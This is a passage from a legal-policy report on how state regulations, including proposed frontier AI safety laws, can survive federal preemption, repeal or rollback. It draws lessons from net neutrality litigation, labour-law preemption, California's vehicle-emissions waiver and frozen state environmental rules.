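The providers asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, and not one judge voted to do so. They dropped the suit in May 2022 without going to the Supreme Court, as Stanford Law School's *ISPs Drop Legal Fight Against California Net Neutrality Law* (2022) recounts. The dismissal was without prejudice, so they may sue again. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) points out that the decision binds courts only in the Ninth Circuit, although that includes Washington and Oregon,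 which have net neutrality laws of their own. The judges were also ruling on a request for a preliminary injunction, so they decided only what was likely to happen at trial. After *Mozilla*, a commentary on the Harvard Law Review's site, *Administrative Law Recent Case*, warned that companies could still defeat state laws one at a time, but they have not defeated California's.

The FCC reinstated its rules in 2024, under Biden, but they never took effect. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set them aside in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). Earlier courts had deferred to whichever reading of the statute the FCC favoured at the time, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, which the Supreme Court ended in 2024. The Sixth Circuit read the statute for itself and held that broadband is an information service, so the FCC cannot impose net neutrality through the classification it had used.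 The court refused a rehearing in March 2025, according to Law360's *In re* (2025). Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review* (2025) announced in August that the groups defending the rules would not appeal to the Supreme Court.

The law firm Perkins Coie's *Why FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down* explains that the ruling ended the federal rule unless Congress acts, but left the state laws alone. The ruling probably made those laws safer. Before 2025, a future FCC could have taken back its power over broadband, set a weak national rule and tried to displace stricter state ones. Now it would first have to overcome the Sixth Circuit's reading of the statute.

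A state has the most freedom to act where the federal agency has the least power, so a drafter should check the federal repeal notice for the agency's reason. *ACA Connects* supports the state if the agency wrote that it lacks authority, and *Sprietsma* supports it if the agency wrote that the evidence was too thin. The state's rule is at risk if an agency with clear authority concludes that companies should be free of the duty it repealed, because companies will then cite *Ray*.

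This also bears on the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on state AI laws. To override a state law it dislikes, the commission would have to identify a power that Congress gave it, such as its power over deceptive business practices, and show that the law actually conflicts with its use of that power.

California won, but litigation delayed its law by two years. SB 822 was due to take effect in January 2019. The state agreed not to enforce it while *Mozilla* was pending, and no judge cleared it for enforcement until February 2021. In the meantime, Californians had neither the federal rule nor the state one.

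### When Congress has closed the field to the states

In labour law, by contrast, the states cannot step in even when the federal agency stops working. The National Labor Relations Act protects workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose five members the president appoints, enforces it. In *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959) the Supreme Court held that states may not regulate conduct that the act even "arguably" protects or prohibits. The Court wanted one body to apply one set of procedures everywhere.

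On 27 January 2025 Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which left the board with two members, one fewer than the law requires to decide cases. The NLRB's regional staff could still investigate complaints and run elections. But if an employer objected to a judge's ruling, the ruling had no legal effect until the board adopted it, which it could not do with two members.

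New York responded in September 2025 by extending its own labour law to workers covered by the federal act. The state's Public Employment Relations Board could take their cases unless the NLRB obtained a federal court order asserting its jurisdiction. Ten days later, a union filed a charge with the state board over the dismissal of its vice president from an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island. Similar charges were already before the NLRB, and Amazon sued to block the state law.

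In *Amazon.com Services LLC v. New York State Public Employment Relations Board* (2025), New York argued that the NLRB's lack of a quorum was a historically unique circumstance that justified an exception to *Garmon*. Judge Eric Komitee of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York found no such exception in the Supreme Court's decisions and declined to create one. He reasoned that Congress, when it required a quorum, must have foreseen that the board would sometimes lack one. And in *Garmon* itself, California's courts had no power to hear the case even though the NLRB had declined to take it.

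Congress made one exception in 1959, when it amended the act to let states take disputes that the NLRB formally declines because their effect on commerce is too small. The NLRB had not formally declined any disputes here, and it was suing New York in another court to protect its jurisdiction.

The injunction became permanent on 20 July 2026. By then the state could no longer rely on its best fact, the NLRB's lack of a quorum. *Federal Court Permanently Enjoins New York State’s Effort to Replace the NLRB* (Eron and Gruttadaurio, 2026) reports that the NLRB had regained a quorum less than a month after the first ruling, and that the court considered the NLRB's effectiveness a problem for Congress to solve. New York then agreed that the judgment binds it with respect to everyone, and the NLRB dropped its own suit.

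California drafted its law, AB 288, with more care, and part of it is still in effect. The law let workers go to the state board in two situations. The first was when they had lost federal coverage because the federal act was repealed or narrowed, or because a court blocked its enforcement in their own case. The second was when the NLRB had "expressly or impliedly ceded" their case. The law treated a case as ceded if the NLRB had no quorum, if a Supreme Court ruling on the removal of members had ended its independence, if a court had halted the case on constitutional grounds, or if the case had sat for too long, generally six months and in some appeals twelve.

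California argued that Congress had excluded the states on the assumption that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) would be independent and working. In *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California*, issued on 26 December 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted the NLRB's request for an injunction in part. According to CalChamber's *Federal Court Largely Suspends California’s New Labor Law* and Mondaq's *Court Grants Partial Preliminary Injunction on AB 288 Enforcement*, California may not act on the grounds that the NLRB lacks a quorum or is slow. It may still act where a court has barred the NLRB from handling a particular case, or where a change in the law or a court decision has ended a worker's federal coverage.

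MacDonald and Rosenquist, in *Federal Court (Mostly) Blocks California's Push into Labor Law*, expected that both sides might appeal. According to WLF's *National Labor Relations Board v. State of California* (2026), the case was still before the trial court in September 2026, when business groups filed a brief, prepared by the same two lawyers, urging the court to block the rest of the law. The surviving parts could therefore still be blocked.

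The court's distinction is still useful. Where Congress has closed a field, a fallback rule has a chance if it applies to people or conduct that federal law no longer covers, but it fails if federal law still covers the conduct and a federal agency neglects it. Congress has not closed the field of AI, because it has created no exclusive AI regulator. If it does create one, a state would need an opening in the federal statute itself, such as the 1959 labour provision or conditional preemption, under which federal law displaces state law only while stated conditions hold. Congress can also let a state regulate in a closed field with federal permission, as it did with California's vehicle-emissions waiver.

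### Whether a displaced state law comes back

Congress may pass a law that preempts an existing state law. If Congress later repeals the federal law, the state needs to know whether its old law resumes or whether the legislature has to pass it again.

Congress passed a national bankruptcy act in 1867, which displaced state insolvency laws until Congress repealed it in 1878. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that the act had only suspended Louisiana's insolvency law, which took effect again after the repeal without a new vote.

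A few years later, in *In re Rahrer* (1891), the Court applied similar reasoning to Kansas's ban on alcohol. The Constitution had prevented Kansas from enforcing the ban against liquor imported in its original packages, until Congress passed a statute removing that protection. Kansas could then enforce its law against that liquor without re-enacting the ban. The Court stressed that Kansas had the power to pass the law and had only lacked the power to apply it to certain goods. A law that a state never had any power to pass might be treated differently.

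A state law may not revive when a federal barrier is lifted if the state has since replaced it. When the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, prosecutors and legislators in Wisconsin disagreed about whether an 1849 ban, which the legislature had never formally repealed, had come back into force. In 2025 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that the many later abortion statutes had replaced the ban by implication. A state AI law could be replaced in the same way if the legislature passed milder AI statutes during ten years of federal preemption without mentioning the older law.

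The original act can reduce that risk by providing that federal preemption suspends the duty without repealing it, that the duty resumes as soon as the preemption ends, and that later AI statutes repeal it only if they do so expressly. A later legislature can still ignore the last provision, but a court will have clearer evidence of what the state intended. If a court has blocked the law by injunction, the state also has to ask that court to lift it.

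### Limits other than preemption

A state that passes the preemption test can still lose on other grounds, and companies usually raise several at once, as xAI did against Colorado.

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. Companies have argued for a broader rule against state laws that control what happens outside the state. In *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to adopt that rule. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even if the farm was in another state. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers outside California bore most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treated farms inside and outside California alike, and the Court upheld the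 dismissal of their suit.

This helps state AI laws and weakens the complaint in Trump's December 2025 order about states regulating beyond their borders. But the decision was close. An older test lets a court strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. One of the five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted against the producers because she thought judges could not weigh those costs against the moral benefits that Californians wanted. A benefit such as fewer injuries may be easier to weigh. A drafter should tie the duty to developers that offer models in the state and record the local harm it is meant to prevent.

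The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about its product, but much stricter about laws that make it express opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk that their products would expose children to harmful content.

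The First Amendment risk to a frontier AI law depends largely on what developers must report. A duty to report that a model's weights were stolen on a certain date covers only a fact. A duty to publish an assessment of how dangerous the model is comes closer to requiring an opinion, and a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to criticise its own product. The state would reply that the assessment concerns product safety, not public debate. Confidential reports to an agency probably raise fewer difficulties than compulsory publication, but the First Amendment still applies to them. Drafters can put the factual duties in separate sections and include a severability clause, so that those duties survive if a court strikes down the rest. AB 288 had a severability clause.

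**The state's own "no stricter than federal" laws.** Some states forbid their agencies to adopt rules stricter than the corresponding federal ones, usually to reassure businesses that the state will not add to their costs. The Environmental Law Institute's *State Constraints* (2013) found that 36 states had laws that could restrict agencies or local governments from protecting waters that the federal Clean Water Act does not cover. The total includes laws that protect property owners as well as those that directly forbid stricter rules.

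A state law that bars agencies from exceeding federal requirements can carry a federal rollback into state regulation. If the federal government weakens its rule, the state agency may have to weaken its own. If the federal government repeals the rule, the effect depends on the state law's wording. A limit that applies only where a federal rule exists no longer applies, but a general ban on exceeding federal requirements could leave the agency unable to require anything.

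State laws that limit exceeding federal standards mostly bind agencies, because a legislature can always pass a later law that departs from an earlier one. The safest course is to write the main duty and its numbers into the AI safety statute. If an agency has to fill in the details, the statute should authorise it to do so "notwithstanding" any such limit.

### Running the test on an incident-reporting duty

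Suppose a state passes the simple duty mentioned earlier, which requires a developer to report every critical safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. At the end of 2026, no federal statute would bar it. It also would not conflict with the voluntary federal early-access arrangement, since a developer can easily comply with both. The Justice Department could argue that the duty frustrates the president's policy, but under *ACA Connects* that policy could preempt the duty only if it rested on a power that Congress conferred.

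Suppose that in 2027 Congress authorises the Commerce Department to write a national reporting rule, with the vehicle statute's wording on preemption, and that Commerce also sets a 72-hour deadline. The state may keep its rule as long as its definition of an incident matches the federal one. If the state had required reports within 24 hours, it would have to change to 72 or stop enforcing its rule. An identical state rule only requires companies to send a second copy of each report, but it gives the attorney general an independent right to enforce it.

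That right matters most if Commerce keeps its rule but stops enforcing it. The federal standard remains in effect, so it still bars a stricter state rule but not an identical one. New York did not have this option in labour law, because *Garmon* prevents a state from adding its own remedies even for conduct that federal law already prohibits.

If a court strikes down Commerce's rule because the department had too little evidence, the case looks like *Myrick*. The state's 72-hour duty continues, and the legislature may shorten the deadline. The outcome is less certain if Commerce repeals the rule and declares that developers should not have to report incidents to any government. The state would rely on the statute's words "in effect" and on the absence of any federal standard. A developer would cite *Ray* and argue that the repeal was a decision that binds the states. The statute's wording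 gives the state the better argument, but a drafter should expect a lawsuit and perhaps a pause in enforcement like California's.

If Congress had instead given an AI board exclusive authority over incident reports, the state duty would be unenforceable from the start, even if the board did nothing. While the federal statute remained in force, the state could enforce its duty only if the statute made an exception or a change removed some developers or incidents from the board's jurisdiction. If Congress later repealed the whole statute, *Tua* suggests that the state duty would resume.

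The remaining limits mostly affect the wording. The duty should cover developers that offer their models to people in the state, and require them to report the date, the model and what happened. The statute itself should set the deadline, so that limits on agency rules cannot affect it. In case of preemption, the act could add: "This section is suspended only to the extent that federal law bars its enforcement, and resumes when the bar ends." Fining a developer for not reporting during the suspension would be unfair, so the clause should also set a date from which new incidents must be reported, such as 30 days after the bar ends.

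## When the power to act depends on federal consent: California's vehicle-emissions waiver

Congress can bar states from regulating a field and then let one of them do so with federal permission. California has regulated pollution from new cars on those terms since 1967, and for most of that time its rules stayed strict when federal policy did not. In June 2025 Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that cancelled the permission for California's newest standards. Other states that had copied those standards lost the legal basis for their versions at the same time. Congress could offer states a similar arrangement for AI in exchange for a federal ceiling on their rules, so drafters need to know why California's arrangement lasted so long and how it failed.

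### How the waiver works

California began controlling vehicle pollution statewide in 1957. The first federal statute on vehicle emissions, passed in 1965, did not expressly preempt state law, and manufacturers soon feared having to meet a different standard in every state. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting emission standards for new vehicles but made an exception for California. Judge Beryl Howell recounts this history in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on the latest attempt to end the exception.

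The exception is section 209(b) of the Clean Air Act, and California has to ask for it each time. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, adopts a standard and determines that California's standards as a whole protect the public at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to waive the federal ban. After notice and a chance for a public hearing, the EPA must grant the waiver unless it makes one of three findings:

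- California's determination was arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards conflict with another section of the act, which in practice asks whether manufacturers can feasibly meet them.

The EPA may not refuse merely because it would prefer a weaker standard.

Section 177, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states adopt standards identical to the California ones that have a waiver, without needing a waiver of their own, as long as manufacturers get two years' notice. Manufacturers therefore have to build to two standards at most, the federal one and California's. By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. CARB estimated that the states following them accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles, and 25.4% of new heavy-duty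 registrations.

The Clean Air Act bars states from setting "any standard relating to the control of emissions from new motor vehicles", whether or not the EPA has set one. A state that loses its waiver therefore cannot argue that the absence of a federal rule leaves it free to act. The ban in the vehicle safety statute is narrower, because it displaces state standards only while a federal standard is in effect.

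### From the 2013 waiver to the 2025 resolutions

In January 2013 the EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Cars, a California program that combined limits on smog and greenhouse gases with a requirement to sell some zero-emission vehicles. In August 2018, during Trump's first term, the agency proposed withdrawing the greenhouse gas and zero-emission parts, and it did so in September 2019. Section 209(b) contains no language on withdrawing a waiver. In March 2022, under Biden, the EPA restored the waiver. It doubted that the withdrawal was a valid use of its authority, partly because so much time had passed since it granted the waiver.

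Fuel producers challenged the restoration, and in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that they had no standing to sue, because carmakers would probably not have changed their plans if the waiver were struck down. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 20 June 2025, as Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports. The case has since been on hold while the EPA reconsiders its position.

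By then California had newer and stricter rules. The EPA granted a waiver for Advanced Clean Trucks in 2023 and two more at the end of 2024, for the "Omnibus" limits on nitrogen oxides from heavy trucks and for Advanced Clean Cars II. The Federal Register published the latter two on 6 January 2025. According to Jones Day, Advanced Clean Cars II would have raised the electric share of new car sales from 35% in 2026 to 100% in 2035.

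The second Trump administration turned to the Congressional Review Act of 1996 instead of having the EPA withdraw these waivers, as it had in 2019. That withdrawal had taken 13 months, and the next administration had undone it. The act lets Congress strike down a new agency rule by simple majority, without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. The agency may not then reissue the rule "in substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a law allowing it. A later president therefore could not simply restore the waivers, as Biden's EPA had done.

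The Congressional Review Act applies only to rules of general applicability. The EPA had always treated a waiver as an order, which decides one party's case, and it stated in each of the three waiver notices that the act did not apply. The agency sent the notices to Congress in February and March 2025 anyway. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what counts as a rule, concluded in March that the waivers were not rules, and the Senate's parliamentarian agreed. Several senators were reluctant to overrule the parliamentarian, so the Republican leadership proposed a point of order that opened the fast-track procedure to the resolutions, and the Senate adopted it. The House passed the resolutions on 30 April and 1 May, and the Senate passed them on 21 and 22 May. Trump signed them on 12 June, less than four months after the EPA announced its plan.

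### The lawsuits since June 2025

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *California v. United States*, they claim that the EPA's relabelling of the waivers was a pretext, and that the resolutions violate the Congressional Review Act, the separation of powers and the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government.

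The states have a hard case. *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* (Vadum, 2026) reports that at a February 2026 hearing, Judge Haywood Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but pointed out that no court had used the Tenth Amendment theory to strike down legislation. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al* adds that he saw an earlier Ninth Circuit decision about the Congressional Review Act as "a significant challenge" to some claims. The government's lawyer argued that Congress could plainly have preempted California's standards with an ordinary statute, so disapproving the waivers cannot be a flagrant violation of the Constitution. The states can answer that an ordinary statute would have needed far more Senate votes, but a complaint that Congress used the wrong procedure is weaker than one that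 it lacked the power. The case was still pending in November 2026.

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, including the 2009, 2013 and 2022 waivers for cars, and in July it added two for ships and harbour craft. These waivers supported the standards California would fall back on if it permanently lost its newest ones. This time California sued the EPA before Congress had voted. On 2 September Judge Howell temporarily barred the agency from treating the four waivers as rules because she found that the relabelling was probably unlawful. The EPA had argued both that it had determined that the waivers were rules and that it had reclassified nothing, which Howell called "Orwellian doublethink". However, the ruling could not make Congress return the reports it had already received.

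The administration appealed on 15 September. *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that Howell had also ruled against the EPA on the ship and harbour-craft waivers. On 4 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn the September ruling. According to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026), the Senate had by then effectively run out of time to vote on the resolutions. Democrats will control Congress from January, so a new vote by simple majority is unlikely for at least two years. The three newest waivers will stay cancelled unless a court revives them or Congress passes a law.

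### What the states have left

In February 2026 the EPA also announced the repeal of its 2009 endangerment finding, the determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding was the legal basis for federal greenhouse gas limits on vehicles, so the repeal affects all of them. Environmental groups sued within a week, according to Vadum.

The Clean Air Act bars state vehicle-emissions standards even where no federal standard is in effect, so the reasoning of *Myrick*, the truck brake case, does not free the states to act when a federal standard is absent. A state could argue that if the act gives the EPA no power over greenhouse gases, its ban on state standards does not reach them either. That argument has some logic, but a state that won with it would have shown that the EPA cannot regulate these gases, which would hurt every state that wants a strong federal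 rule.

An August 2026 decision suggests that courts will not readily let states regulate where the federal government has withdrawn. Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York’s Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) describes how a federal judge struck down a New York law that sought $75 billion from fossil fuel companies for past emissions. The judge held that the Clean Air Act preempted the law, more than six months after the EPA announced the repeal. The law did not set vehicle standards, so the case is only indirect evidence.

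In May 2025 CARB told manufacturers that it would keep enforcing the three sets of standards even if Trump signed the resolutions. In August it retreated, issuing a new advisory that gave manufacturers three ways to get a vehicle approved for sale: meet the disapproved standards, meet the previous California standards, or submit a federal certificate. The third option let a company sell a truck in California that met only the federal standard. CARB reserved the right to enforce the disapproved standards if a court revived the waivers, even for vehicles sold in the meantime. Governor Gavin Newsom also ordered CARB to draft replacement rules and to list the manufacturers that kept complying, so that the state could favour them in purchasing and incentives.

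The resolutions also removed the legal basis for the three sets of standards in every state that had copied them, because Section 177 lets states copy only standards that have a waiver. Copies of older California standards remain lawful while the older waivers stand, which is partly why the 2026 dispute matters outside California. State frontier AI laws are less exposed to this risk, because New York can enforce its law even if California can't enforce its own.

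### Company agreements as a second line of defence

California's backup for losing a waiver was getting manufacturers to promise to comply anyway. It has tried this twice, with very different results.

Around the time the EPA withdrew California's waiver in 2019, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen made independent agreements with the state to keep reducing emissions. They had already spent the money to update their fleets, and demand for electric cars was growing. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether four of the companies had colluded, and closed it in early 2020 without taking action. Antitrust law constrains such deals because rivals who agree on what they will sell may be restricting competition. A company that makes its own agreement with a state runs less risk. The carmakers' promises had to cover less than three years before the EPA restored the waiver.

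The second attempt was the Clean Truck Partnership, which CARB announced in July 2023 with ten manufacturers, including Daimler, Volvo, PACCAR and Navistar (now International), and their trade association. The association had called California's nitrogen oxide limits for trucks unachievable in 2020 and sued in 2022 over the short time allowed to meet them. To avoid more such lawsuits, CARB agreed to give the companies more time and to bring its nitrogen oxide standard into line with the federal one. In return, the companies promised not to challenge California's truck rules or their waivers, and to meet the rules in California "irrespective of the outcome of any litigation challenging the waivers".

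As a fallback rule, the agreement had the advantage of a fixed baseline date. It committed the companies to the requirement, "as it existed on April 28, 2023", that all new trucks be zero-emission from model year 2036. It had two serious gaps, though. The companies promised to comply regardless of lawsuits or disputes over CARB's authority, but the agreement did not mention a vote of Congress, which is how the waivers were overturned. The agreement also set no penalty for a breach, whereas a company that sells a vehicle in California without the required certificate can owe up to $48,788 for each one.

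The Clean Truck Partnership collapsed within days in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Daimler Truck North America LLC v. CA Air Resources Board* (2025) gives the sequence. On 7 August the Justice Department wrote to Daimler, Volvo and International, telling them to stop complying with the agreement on the grounds that it was a disguised way to enforce preempted rules. The letters threatened no penalty. On 10 August the three companies and PACCAR told the Federal Trade Commission that the agreement had become unenforceable when Trump signed the resolutions, and that each would decide independently what to sell. The next day all four sued California. According to the FTC's *Clean Truck Partnership Closing Statement*, the four companies control roughly 99% of the American heavy-duty truck market.

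A business group had already sued the agreement's signatories in Illinois in December 2024. Nebraska's attorney general had also sued the manufacturers for signing it, and his office claimed victory when the parties settled with a joint statement about the agreement's status. The Justice Department then filed complaints against CARB in California and Illinois. A company that signs an agreement with one state can therefore face lawsuits from other states, its customers and the federal government. An AI developer's lawyers would raise that risk before letting it sign a similar agreement.

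CARB sued the four truck makers for breach of contract on 27 October 2025, asking a court to order them to comply. Four days later, the federal judge hearing the truck makers' own case temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the Partnership. The judge found serious questions about whether the Clean Air Act preempted the Partnership, mainly because of the 2036 requirement. California had never obtained a waiver for that requirement and had withdrawn its request for one in January 2025. The judge also thought the injunction would do CARB little harm, since the state was already letting manufacturers sell trucks that met only the federal standard.

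Although the state lost on the agreement it had tried to enforce, the same judge refused to block the three sets of standards because CARB was not enforcing them. The ruling is preliminary, and Law360's *Daimler Truck North America LLC et al v. CA Air Resources Board et al* shows both sides still filing arguments in June 2026, with CARB maintaining that the resolutions were unlawful.

This weakens the case for binding agreements as protection against a federal ceiling. If a contract only restates a rule the state may no longer impose, a court may treat a lawsuit to enforce the contract as an attempt to impose the rule. The risk is smaller when the federal government has merely repealed its own rule, because nothing then bars the state from requiring the same conduct. It is also smaller if the state gets the promise in exchange for something it lawfully controls, such as a purchase or the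 settlement of a genuine legal claim.

AI companies' safety commitments are mostly weaker than the Partnership. Those made to the Biden administration were voluntary, and a company can usually rewrite its own published safety policy. The Partnership was signed and specific, and it still lasted only about two months after the resolutions. The contrast with the 2019 agreements suggests that whether a promise lasts may depend on what it costs the company to keep. In 2019 the carmakers promised to do what they had already paid for, while the truck makers in the Partnership promised something they had called unachievable. An AI developer will probably keep testing its models for dangerous abilities, because it wants the results anyway. A promise to delay a profitable release while rivals go ahead is much less likely to last unless a law requires it.

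A state that still wants an agreement can avoid the Partnership's worst mistakes:

- Sign with each developer separately, which reduces the antitrust risk.
- Set a penalty for each breach and a fixed term.
- State that the duties continue after a repeal, a court ruling or an act of Congress, as far as the law allows.
- Make each duty severable, since the 2036 requirement alone did most of the damage in court.
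- Leave the developer free to challenge state rules in court. The truck makers argued that California had violated their freedom of speech, and their promise not to sue made that argument easier.

### Whether decades of service outweigh the loss

The waiver's record suggests that relying on federal permission can be worthwhile. The EPA has granted more than 100 waivers under presidents of both parties and has denied only one request in full, a denial it reversed in 2009. The first federal emission standards largely copied California's, and California required on-board diagnostics, the systems behind the "check engine" light, two years before Congress did. Few state AI laws are likely to influence an industry for 58 years, and without the exception California could not lawfully have set its own standards after 1967.

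The waiver also held up reasonably well through an ordinary change of president. The 2019 withdrawal was partial, some of the largest carmakers kept to the standards, and the next administration restored the waiver. It ended when majorities in both houses of Congress and the president all wanted to end it and were willing to bypass the usual procedure. No state law is safe from that combination, because with 60 votes in the Senate the same majority could pass a preemption statute.

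Congress could cancel the waiver without the 60 Senate votes usually needed to repeal a federal statute. Nobody had tested this because for nearly thirty years no administration had sent a waiver to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. The waiver's long success therefore depended partly on restraint, which a drafter cannot write into a law. The record supports accepting a waiver when the alternative is a federal ceiling with no exceptions, but not giving up a federal floor in exchange for one. The California Attorney General's Office made a similar point after the September ruling, arguing that federal standards should be "a baseline" and not "a ceiling".

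### What to ask for in an AI waiver

States currently need no permission to regulate frontier AI. If Congress proposes a ceiling on state rules and will not accept a savings clause, state officials could ask for a waiver with better terms than section 209(b). They should keep that section's best feature, the requirement that the agency grant the waiver unless it can prove one of a few narrow objections.

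The clause should also set a deadline for the agency to decide on a request. California adopted its Omnibus truck limits in 2021, asked for a waiver in 2022 and received it at the end of 2024. Developers would release several generations of AI models in that time. A request could count as granted if the agency has not refused it within, say, 120 days.

The statute should set rules for withdrawing a waiver, since section 209(b) has none. It could allow withdrawal only if the agency finds that the state's rule has become less protective than the federal one, and only after a year's notice. It should also settle whether Congress can overturn a waiver under the Congressional Review Act, as it did with California's: "A waiver under this section is an order and is not a rule for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act." A Senate majority could ignore that sentence, as it set aside the parliamentarian's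 advice in 2025, but the agency would have a harder time defending in court a decision to treat a waiver as a rule. The agency should have to notify the state well before sending anything to Congress, because Howell's injunction came after Congress had received the reports on the four waivers.

Every state should be able to apply for its own waiver, so that other states do not depend on one state keeping its waiver. If Congress prefers the section 177 model, a state that has copied a rule should be able to keep it for a few years after the original state loses its waiver. Developers would still face only two standards, and cancelling one waiver would not end the strict rule everywhere at once.

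The state can protect itself further through its own statute. CARB offered manufacturers the previous California standards as an alternative, but only in an advisory two months after the waivers ended, and it also accepted federal certificates. A legislature could make the return to earlier standards automatic: "If the waiver for any version of this section ends, the most recent version with a waiver in force applies." Each time the legislature tightens the rule, it should leave the earlier version and its waiver in place so that the state has a lawful version to return to.

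## Copying a rule before it is weakened: lessons from environmental law

Where federal law leaves a state free to act, its legislature can copy a federal duty into state law. A company then still owes the duty to the state if the federal government drops it. These mirrored obligations have been used longest in environmental law, because the main federal pollution statutes mostly set floors and some states have tried to keep federal standards that a new president was relaxing. Laws that froze rules a state already enforced have held up well, but those that relied on agencies to respond to a rollback later have achieved much less.

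### Fixed and moving copies

The date is the most important wording in a copied rule. If a state had copied the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 executive order by requiring "every report that federal law requires", those state duties would have ended when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. They would all have continued if the state had instead required "every report that federal law required on 19 January 2025". The present-tense version is a moving copy, which changes whenever the federal text changes. Adding a baseline date makes it a fixed copy.

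Moving copies are common because they are convenient. Companies follow one set of definitions, and the state picks up federal improvements without a vote, but it picks up rollbacks the same way. Wilkerson (2024), in *Sackett and Stitching Together Nonfederal Environmental Law*, notes that about half the states rely on the federal definition of "waters of the United States" in their own rules for fresh water. In May 2023, the Supreme Court narrowed that definition in *Sackett v. EPA* to exclude wetlands without a "continuous surface connection" to a larger body of water. Protection in those states shrank too, although no state legislature had voted for the change.

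A moving copy may also be unlawful. State constitutions give lawmaking power to the legislature, and a statute that automatically adopts a federal agency's future rules arguably gives some of that power to an outside body. Courts in some states have struck down such statutes or read them as adopting only the text that existed when the legislature voted. A fixed copy avoids the problem because legislators can read what they are adopting.

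A fixed copy becomes outdated, and it can also come to conflict with a federal ceiling. The vehicle safety statute, for instance, requires a state standard to be identical to any federal standard in effect on the same subject. A copy meets that requirement when the state adopts it, but fails if the federal agency later weakens its rule without repealing it. A baseline date therefore gives the most protection under a federal floor, or where no federal rule remains.

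### California's frozen air rules

New source review is a federal program for controlling pollution from factories, power plants and similar sites. Before building or substantially altering a large site, the owner must get a permit and install strong pollution controls, and in areas with poor air must also offset the new emissions. On 31 December 2002, the EPA under George W. Bush published changes so that alterations would trigger a review less often. California responded within a year with SB 288, printed in the state code as the California Legislature's *Protect California Air Act Of 2003* (2007).

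SB 288 bars California's local air districts, which issue these permits, from making their new source review rules less strict than they were on 30 December 2002. That was the day before the first federal changes appeared in the Federal Register, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 288 District Rules*.

Legislators froze the districts' own rules, which were typically stricter than the federal minimum. Copying the federal text instead would have given less protection. The districts were also already enforcing their rules, so California had no new program to design, staff or explain to companies.

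The act also bars a district from relaxing an owner's duties by changing its definitions, its thresholds or the way it calculates emissions. Legislators froze the existing definition of "routine maintenance", which the EPA had proposed to loosen but had not yet changed. The act also prevents a district from making its monitoring and record-keeping less "enforceable, or publicly accessible".

If the state air board finds, after a public hearing, that a district has fallen below the baseline, it must promptly write replacement rules for that district. A district may still replace a rule that has proved unworkable for technical reasons, or ease one that causes substantial hardship if it cuts emissions elsewhere by the same amount within about three years. Each change needs substantial evidence and the board's approval. Large existing polluters must still get permits and use the best available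 controls.

Legislators also ordered the board to publish the federal regulations as they stood on the baseline date, along with a 1990 draft manual on how to apply them. The board keeps an online archive of each district's frozen rules. Without those documents, a company could dispute what the baseline required, and few officials would remember the requirements after twenty years.

The freeze has outlasted the administration that prompted it, and the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 288 Provisions* still sets out which changes the freeze allows. It is harder to judge how much pollution the freeze prevented, because some districts would have kept their strict rules anyway.

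### The broader bill that Newsom vetoed

In 2019 California's legislature tried to do the same for a much wider set of federal rules. SB 1, by Senate leader Toni Atkins, would have let state agencies adopt protections under federal laws including the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Fair Labor Standards Act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defying environmentalists, Newsom vetoes bill to block Trump’s Endangered Species Act rollback* (2019). The baseline was January 2017, when Trump first took office. The Assembly passed the bill on 13 September, according to Plural's *California Environmental, Public Health, and Workers Defense Act of 2019* (2019), and Governor Gavin Newsom said the next day that he would veto it.

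In *SB 1 Veto Message*, Newsom (2019) wrote that he disagreed about the bill's "efficacy and necessity" and that the state was already fighting the rollbacks with every tool it had. He was more specific in an earlier statement, which appears in California Sportsman's *Gov. Newsom To Veto Bill Meant Help Block Environmental Rollbacks*, where he said the bill gave the state no new authority and limited its ability "to rely upon the best available science".

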